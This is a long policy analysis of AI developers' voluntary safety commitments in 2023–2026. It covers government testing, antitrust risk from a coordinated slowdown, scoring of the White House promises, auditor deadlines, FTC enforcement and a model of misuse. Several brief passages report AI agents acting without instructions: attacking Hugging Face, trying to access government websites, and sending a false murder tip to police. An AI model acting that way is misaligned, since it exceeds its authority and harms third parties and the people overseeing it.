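Anthropic has asked for regulation, so a wish to avoid it doesn't explain the company's conduct. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks including hacking and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a law would add little expense for a company that already tests its models, and more for less prepared competitors. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

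In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself, but wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". Either motive could lead a company to ask for a testing law. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

Companies that oppose federal regulation have reason to be wary of joining. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden argue that the voluntary framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A company might join to make a law unnecessary and end up helping officials develop the methods that a law would need. But by joining early, it can influence those methods.

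Testing is probably the clearest benefit of taking part. Government testers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and the companies fixed many of them. A private security firm could do some of this work, but it couldn't offer classified knowledge of weapons programmes. A company that stays out doesn't get its own safeguards tested, so it can't free-ride on the companies that take part. The tests take up a lot of engineers' time, so they are worth most to a company that intends to fix what the testers find.

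Government contracts are a less certain reward. Levi and colleagues, who are lawyers, warn that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, and becoming trusted partners, but the order sets no penalty for staying out. Governments can make the reward explicit. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered members of one voluntary programme less frequent reporting and faster permit reviews (Innes and Sam, 2008). The AI companies have no such assurance, and Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI did not stop the Defense Department from labelling it a supply chain risk in a dispute over contract terms.

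A good reputation may help a developer win business customers, who can't easily judge how safe a model is. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a company whose customers can't observe how clean its products are. The company has an incentive to lower its standards if it deals with customers only once, but may maintain them to build a reputation if it deals with customers repeatedly.

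Amodei calls Anthropic's approach a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Something like it happened in September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like that of Anthropic's own risk staff and to let them publish unfavourable findings, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that day. CAISI's tests do less for a company's reputation because the center doesn't publish the results, so customers can learn that a company takes part but not how well its models did.

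Taking part might also protect a company in court. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, the developer could cite government testing as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. In *New AI Executive Order* (2026), Cooper, Cease and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block warn that a company that declines testing could face criticism if its model later harms national security.

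But the tests also create records, and a report of a weakness that the company left unfixed would help the hospital. A company that breaks a public promise about its safeguards also risks action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Congress encouraged companies to share technical information about cyber threats by limiting their liability for doing so in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but the act doesn't cover handing over models for testing. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress in November to renew the act before it expires on 11 December 2026, citing its legal protections as an incentive to share.

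Fear of retaliation became a much stronger motive after the order against Anthropic. Six days later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that other leading labs were "working out how to comply" with the new framework, even though it is voluntary. Loesel, an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, had warned in May that a government able to block a model's release could extract concessions from its developer. In Loesel's example, officials first ask for safeguards against hacking and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

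Fear encourages companies to cooperate only if cooperating lowers their risk. Anthropic let officials test Fable before its launch and lost the model anyway, so other companies might conclude that joining lowers their risk only slightly. In the invented example, a reduction from 20% to 15% was not enough to make joining worthwhile. But the administration's account suggests that cooperating can protect a company, since officials said they acted only after Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

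### What joining costs

Levi and colleagues advise developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access, and advise the developers' customers to expect delays. How much a delay harms a company depends on what else it would be doing in that time. OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of testing for GPT-5.6, so part of its delay did it little harm.

A company with a finished model and a competitor close behind could lose much more. Suppose the model would earn an extra $10 million a day until a competitor launches an equally good one on a fixed date (again, invented figures). A 30-day delay then costs $300 million. If the competitor also has to wait 30 days, the company keeps the same number of days in the lead and loses very little. The cost of joining therefore depends heavily on whether competitors join.

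Companies also risk exposing trade secrets, such as the safeguard designs they show to testers. Cooper and colleagues advise developers to insist on legal and technical protection for their information, which could leak through espionage or public records requests. The executive order calls for such protection. The government has also refused to release its records on the framework, which probably reassured companies about records requests.

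When companies discuss slowing down, their biggest worry is losing ground to competitors. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Infobae pointed out that, under Amodei's September plan, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, but limits on the pace of development would depend on cooperation from other companies and governments.

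Guidance on misuse is much less demanding than a slowdown, but a company can still lose customers if it adopts stricter safeguards. When Fable returned in July, it passed more requests to weaker models. A programmer whose legitimate work triggered the safeguards could easily have switched to a competitor.

### Antitrust risk and the slowdown lawsuit

Companies could overcome much of the free-rider problem by agreeing to all take the same steps. Maxwell and colleagues favoured allowing such agreements on pollution, because companies that would do nothing separately can then act voluntarily together. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could leave customers with worse products.

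On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They say that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the four hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

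According to the lawsuit, most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The lawsuit also cites the July statement. The subscribers object to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

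To win, they will have to prove an agreement, since competitors may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. The public statements are weak evidence of one. Altman wrote that OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Financial Express quotes neither committing to a speed or date.

Private contacts between the companies could matter more. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane doesn't appear to have said whether the companies discussed the pace of development. No court seems to have ruled on the case yet.

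Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

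Some opponents think an antitrust exemption would help the largest companies keep out competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out one for such powerful companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules.

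Some say companies don't need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier lab that had a concern.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argued for a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on security. A company may avoid legal cooperation if it isn't sure that it's legal. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from enforcement agencies would help. For example, a company could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether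 the department would challenge it.

Whether antitrust law already allows an agreement between AI developers depends on what they agree to do. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert pointed to a bigger obstacle, the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The court rejected public safety as a defence for the society's ban on competitive bidding. An agreement to slow AI development might fail for the same reason, even if it made people safer.

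Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can already initiate voluntary agreements that competitors can carry out with much less antitrust risk, provided the attorney general first finds them necessary for national defence. Trump has authorised such agreements in the current term for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. In September, Trump seemed unlikely to do the same for an AI slowdown, having called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reported.

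Most voluntary guidance on misuse carries little of this risk. A testing agreement involves one company and a government institute, and companies can follow NIST's written practices without consulting each other. The risk increases if companies jointly decide when to release models or which customers to refuse.

### Closed, open and Chinese developers

Companies that keep their models on their own servers probably gain the most from taking part. They can fix a safeguard after release, ban an account, or limit a model to approved customers, so they can act on almost anything a tester tells them.

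A developer of open-weight models gets most of the benefit before release, because it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It can still give defenders private access for a month before publishing the weights. But if testers find that users can easily remove the safeguards from a dangerous model, the only effective remedy may be not to publish it. That would do much more harm to a company whose business depends on open models. Such a company also has more to fear from a binding rule, which might forbid it to publish its best models. It therefore has a strong reason to help make a rule unnecessary, but also reason to worry that test results will become evidence for one.

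Smaller developers may expect larger ones to do the work. Dawson and Segerson cite a European survey that found a lot of free-riding by small and medium-sized companies in agreements made through trade associations. This free-riding did not necessarily weaken the environmental results much, since a small factory causes only a little of the pollution. A small company's open-weight model could do far more damage, because any attacker can download it.

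Chinese laboratories have even less reason to join an American scheme. CAISI can test their open-weight models without permission, so they don't need to cooperate to get an evaluation, and they have little prospect of winning American government contracts. They also have to satisfy their own government's binding rules first. According to Loesel, China began requiring public AI services to undergo security assessments and register in 2023, and officials then withheld approval until models met their political requirements as well as their safety standards.

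Amodei gave Chinese companies another reason for distrust when he wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared the proposed cooperation to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies may still adopt safeguards to satisfy foreign business customers or prevent misuse at home, but an American request gives them little additional reason to do so.

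### Candour under threat

Supporters of voluntary schemes hope that companies will be more open with an adviser than with an inspector. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) describes voluntary environmental agreements as a less confrontational alternative to traditional regulation. But if the threat of regulation persuades a company to join, it also gives the company a reason to hide weaknesses. If reporting a weakness could lead the government to restrict a model, the company's best strategy may be to take part but disclose very little.

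Direct access to a model reduces this problem, because testers can find many weaknesses themselves. But they depend on the company to tell them what customers have tried to do with the model, how often the company's monitoring has missed something, and which risks worry its staff. A company could withhold this information and still give testers all the access it had agreed to.

Showing CAISI a weakness is particularly risky for a developer because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Fable and can take a model off the market. Axios reported that CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dealt with the matter abroad. UK AISI has no power comparable to the department's, so companies should find it easier to be frank with UK AISI. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether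 they are, because CAISI doesn't publish its findings.

The June order didn't end all disclosure by the companies. In September, as Infobae reported, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had had incidents similar to, but less serious than, one in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions. But the disclosure supported his case for slowing the whole industry, and the incidents didn't involve misuse by customers, so it is weak evidence that a company would report a gap in its safeguards a week before a launch.

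Congress could make such reports less risky for companies by giving them a short grace period to fix any weakness they disclose, during which the government could not restrict the model. The 2015 cyber law already protects some information that companies share. A dangerous model might stay on sale during that time, so the grace period would need an exception for emergencies. Companies would have to trust officials not to use that exception too readily.

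## What companies promised and how much they did

Frontier developers have signed three sets of public safety promises to governments, at the White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026. Because these promises are public, unlike most testing agreements, outsiders can try to check whether the companies kept them.

### The White House promises of 2023

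Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length.

Four of the eight promises are closely related to misuse. In the one on red-teaming, companies agreed to test new models themselves and to bring in independent experts. They agreed to look at how a model could make it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and how it could help someone find or exploit security flaws. The text allows for the fact that hacking skills also have defensive uses, so a company might reasonably keep them in its product.

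The companies also promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They promised to protect unreleased model weights by storing them securely, giving access only to staff who need it, and running a programme to detect threats from insiders. They promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by a model.

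The other four promises cover labels for AI-made images and audio, public reports on new models, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The public reports are also relevant to misuse, because companies agreed to include their tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered no released model when it was signed. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the promises, as Wang and colleagues note in the conference version of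 their paper.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, a more international group than the White House list. According to Wang and colleagues, it included Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai.

The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, each company would describe which risks it would consider intolerable, how it will test whether a model comes close to them, and what it will do if one does. The signatories also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set. The commitments refer to "severe risks" and leave each company to decide whether that means hacking, weapons or something else.

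The largest American signatories have all published frameworks. But OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs in 2023, and Google published its own a few days before the summit, so these three mostly promised to do what they were already doing.

Checking whether a company has published a framework is much easier than telling whether it would hold back a profitable model because of it. The company writes the limits and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. There is some logic to this, since attackers can switch to the competitor's model, but it also means that OpenAI's safeguards could end up depending on those of the least careful developer.

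### The White House accord of 2026

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the third set of promises at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. (The White House has since listed Elon Musk's company as SpaceX.)

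The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
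2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises about who should check a company's work, but vaguer about the work itself. None of its four layers includes protecting model weights, paying for reports of weaknesses, sharing information with other companies or publishing test results. The wording on hacking is mainly about models that break into systems without being instructed to, after several such incidents over the summer. The companies promised to monitor capabilities that people could use to hack or to design weapons, but did not say what they would do when they found them.

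Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of these practices were already in place at the six companies. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

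Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of promises, sent leaders to the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Neither did the chip company AMD or the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
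| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

Microsoft's absence matters less for testing, because it has agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI. But it has not promised the White House that it will hire an outside auditor or set up a board committee.

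### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check on any of these promises, scoring all 16 companies that signed the 2023 set. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording.

They used only evidence that the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They searched by hand and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and otherwise got nothing.

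Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. All four researchers then discussed the rest and agreed on a score for each. Since roughly half of the final scores were 1, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is decent but not impressive. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the promises and the uneven detail in what companies publish.

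One indicator concerns insider threats. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program" that matched the protection for their most valuable trade secrets, and the researchers looked for public evidence that each company had one. Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic got the point, because its published security standard includes such a programme. OpenAI and Microsoft got the other two points available for weight security because they had described a secure research environment and controls on access.

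The researchers could be strict in their scoring. Adobe said it tested its image generator, Firefly, with an internal red team, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it didn't make clear which risks the team had looked at.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. The average was 52%.

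| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Information sharing | 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Weight security | 17% | None |
| Outside reporting of weaknesses | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Labelling AI-made content | 92% | 14 companies |
| Public reporting | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Google |
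| Using AI on society's problems | 35% | None |

The overall average overstates how well the companies did on misuse. Many of them got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio only because they didn't make any. Without that promise, the average falls to about 46%. On the four promises most closely connected with misuse (the first four in the table), the companies together earned about 35% of the available points.

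The companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two of the three points each, and Amazon and Google got one each. Wang and colleagues give an average of 22.9% for this promise in the results section of the conference version, but the average can't be above 21% if 11 companies scored nothing and none got full marks, as they also report. The company scores in the longer version average 17%.

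Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements with what is now CAISI. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 43% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's businesses better. Some of the September signatories, such as Scale AI and Palantir, do little development of frontier models, and a promise to guard model weights means less for a company that has few of them.

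Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, against 39% for other companies. A small part of that gap comes from the scoring, because companies could earn a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and for most of them that forum was the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may also have helped companies keep their promises, but all six members were large companies with a lot of staff for this kind of work, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from that of size and staffing.

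### What public documents can show

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. It may have done the work without publishing anything about it, or the researchers may have missed a document on its website. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

Companies can most easily justify silence about weight security, because a detailed description of how they guard their weights would help a thief. But saying that they have a programme to detect insider threats, or that they limit access to staff who need it, would tell a thief very little. At least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible without giving much away. A company could go further and hire an outside firm to inspect its security, then publish the firm's name, the date, the standard it used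 and whether the company passed.

A point shows only that a company described a practice, not that the practice works. Wang and colleagues also deliberately gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

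The scores also excluded leaks and news reports, in order to treat the companies fairly. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and a whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still got full marks for red-teaming. It had not exactly broken its promise, which didn't specify how long the tests should take. But a government that relied on the score would have missed the report of rushed testing, which it would probably want to know about.

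The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that already had a red team in June 2023 could sign in July and get the point. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did about it and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its promises alongside the actions it has taken, which the researchers praise as a model for others. They also want future promises to define what counts as keeping them, and to vary with what a company does.

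The 2026 accord follows some of this advice. It covers companies that train and release frontier models, and it provides for outside auditors, who can at least check what the companies do. But the auditors report to the board, so the public may learn no more about how the companies carry out the accord than it learned about weight security in 2024.

### Missed and weakened promises

In most of the known failures, a company arguably met the wording of a promise but left out the part that mattered. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* collected several examples in July 2024, a year after the companies made the promises. OpenAI paid bounties for reports of security flaws but excluded problems with its models, which the promise specifically covered. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and cases where a model helped with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman,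 an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said the promise was so vague that a bounty with many exclusions "arguably complies".

This is a serious omission for misuse, because companies should especially want to hear from someone who finds a reliable way to get weapons advice out of a model, and these programmes did not pay for such reports. Yet less than six months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on this promise. Either the companies had improved their programmes in the meantime, or the scoring indicators were too lenient to reflect the exclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked extensively with the government institutes to find jailbreaks.

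Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk on the White House's list. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company instead tested its models for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a step towards self-replication. That seems a reasonable substitute, but Meta had promised to test for self-replication itself.

Some companies rated their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only if a company shared something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems.

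Information sharing seems to have been weak from the start. On the same anniversary, a reporter for MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the companies could cite red-teaming, watermarks and spending on safety research, but had less to show on information sharing, public reports and the reporting of weaknesses by outsiders.

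It is too early to say whether anyone has broken the 2026 accord. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported in October that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government websites and that one had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. This was shortly after Anthropic agreed to ensure its models don't access systems in unintended ways. But nobody was misusing the models, and a company with good controls could still have an occasional incident. The accord doesn't define how many incidents would count as failure.

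### Who will audit the companies

The September accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
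| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines make the accord much easier to check, because each company has to hire an auditor by New Year's Day. But as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies also have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without knowing what to measure. And because the standards are internal, a company that sets itself an easy one should have little trouble passing the audit.

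No company seems to have publicly named its auditor yet. The accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard. It also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

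Desai warns that a firm could help a developer design its safety controls, then approve them as the independent auditor. Another developer might agree with its auditor on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the biggest risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, explain their methods and have their work reviewed by someone else. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the accord does not rule out either problem.

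It is unclear who could do these audits well. Accountants and security assessors know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. They can confirm that a developer ran its biological weapons tests, recorded the results and acted on them, but they probably can't tell whether the tests were any good. Technical evaluators may be able to judge that, though they have less experience of examining how a company is run. Desai thinks audits need both kinds of expertise. CAISI has no role in the four layers, despite its access to classified knowledge.

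The industry already has some standards to build on. According to Deutscher, the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, developed with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large businesses. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offers an examination of a company's security controls together with AIUC's certification, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests could help a business choose a reliable agent, but whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen is a separate question.

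Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators more access than the accord requires, and Anthropic had agreed to let them publish unfavourable findings. If both companies apply those terms to the auditors they hire in December, the public could learn much more from the audits. The accord does not require the other four companies to offer such terms.

### When a broken promise becomes illegal

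The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC act against companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decisions, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. A public promise can be such a claim, so a voluntary promise can acquire legal force even though the government had no power to require it.

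The FTC has long used this power to enforce companies' privacy policies. In 2012 it finalised a settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The FTC generally can't fine a company the first time it deceives customers, so it gets an order against the company and seeks penalties if the company breaks the order. A developer that broke a promise about misuse could therefore expect years of supervision before it faced a large fine.

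The FTC also needs a promise specific enough to show that a company broke it. If a developer's website said that it tested every major model for help with biological weapons before release, and it then released one untested, the FTC would have a fairly simple case to investigate. It could do very little with the 2023 promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Such vague wording made the promises hard for Wang and colleagues to score, and it also protects the companies in court. The dates agreed in December are more useful to the FTC, especially if a company announces that it has hired an independent auditor and that turns out to be false.

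Consumer protection law is poorly suited to misuse, though, because the victims of a cyberattack or a chemical weapon usually aren't the developer's customers. The FTC would have to argue that customers cared whether strangers could use the same model to cause harm. That may be true of a bank or a hospital, but it is harder to show for someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework.

The FTC could instead call weak safeguards "unfair", which doesn't require a broken promise, but its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has argued against using that power broadly. In 2024, when he was a commissioner, the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson dissented, arguing that the law requires proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid, and that the FTC shouldn't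 punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC has since set the Rytr order aside. The Trump administration had told it to review past cases that might burden AI innovation, and it now concentrates on deceptive claims by companies, as the lawyer Anthony DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. A developer is therefore more likely to get into trouble with the FTC for misdescribing its safeguards than for having poor ones.

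On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the FTC had taken its first steps before July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The investigation covers unfair and deceptive practices, and will probably include harm from AI systems that act without instructions.

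Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget reported that it also wanted some of the companies' marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from their top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what happened. The FTC doesn't seem to have said whether it will look at their promises to the White House.

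At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what it might do about them (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It doesn't appear to have announced any charges since.

Ferguson attended the White House meeting where the companies signed the accord, and he is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Companies may take the deadlines more seriously because Ferguson, who helped set them, can also investigate broken promises. But he may be reluctant to bring a case that would reflect badly on an accord the president has compared to a constitution.

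State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws without the FTC. Eight of them sued OpenAI under such laws in October, a day before news of the subpoenas broke.

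## Whether misuse for hacking and weapons has fallen

Misuse of AI for hacking has probably grown since 2025, but nobody has published enough data to tell whether misuse for weapons has risen or fallen. The best-protected models became much harder to trick over the same period, but their safeguards don't stop attackers from switching to other models.

### What would have to be measured

To know whether misuse has fallen, a government would need to know how many people try to misuse models, what share of them get past the safeguards, how much the model then helps them, and how many switch to a different model. For a single model, the first three multiply:

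extra successful attacks = attempts × share that get past safeguards × uplift

An attempt here means one person's whole effort, however many questions they ask the model. Uplift is in percentage points.

Switching changes how the attempts divide between models. If A is the total number of attempts and d is the share that use open-weight models, then:

extra successful attacks = A × [(1 − d) × s₁ × u₁ + d × s₂ × u₂]

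Here s₁ is the share that get past safeguards and u₁ is the uplift, both for closed models, and s₂ and u₂ are the corresponding values for open-weight models. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, s₂ is close to 100%.

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies with a model's help. Closed models are better at hacking, but their developers greatly improve the safeguards, and many attackers switch. (All the figures are invented.)

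| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with closed models | 900 | 400 |
| Share that get past safeguards | 40% | 10% |
| Uplift | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Extra attacks with closed models** | **36** | **4** |
| Attempts with open-weight models | 100 | 600 |
| Share that get past safeguards | 100% | 100% |
| Uplift | 5 points | 5 points |
| **Extra attacks with open-weight models** | **5** | **30** |
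| **Total** | **41** | **34** |

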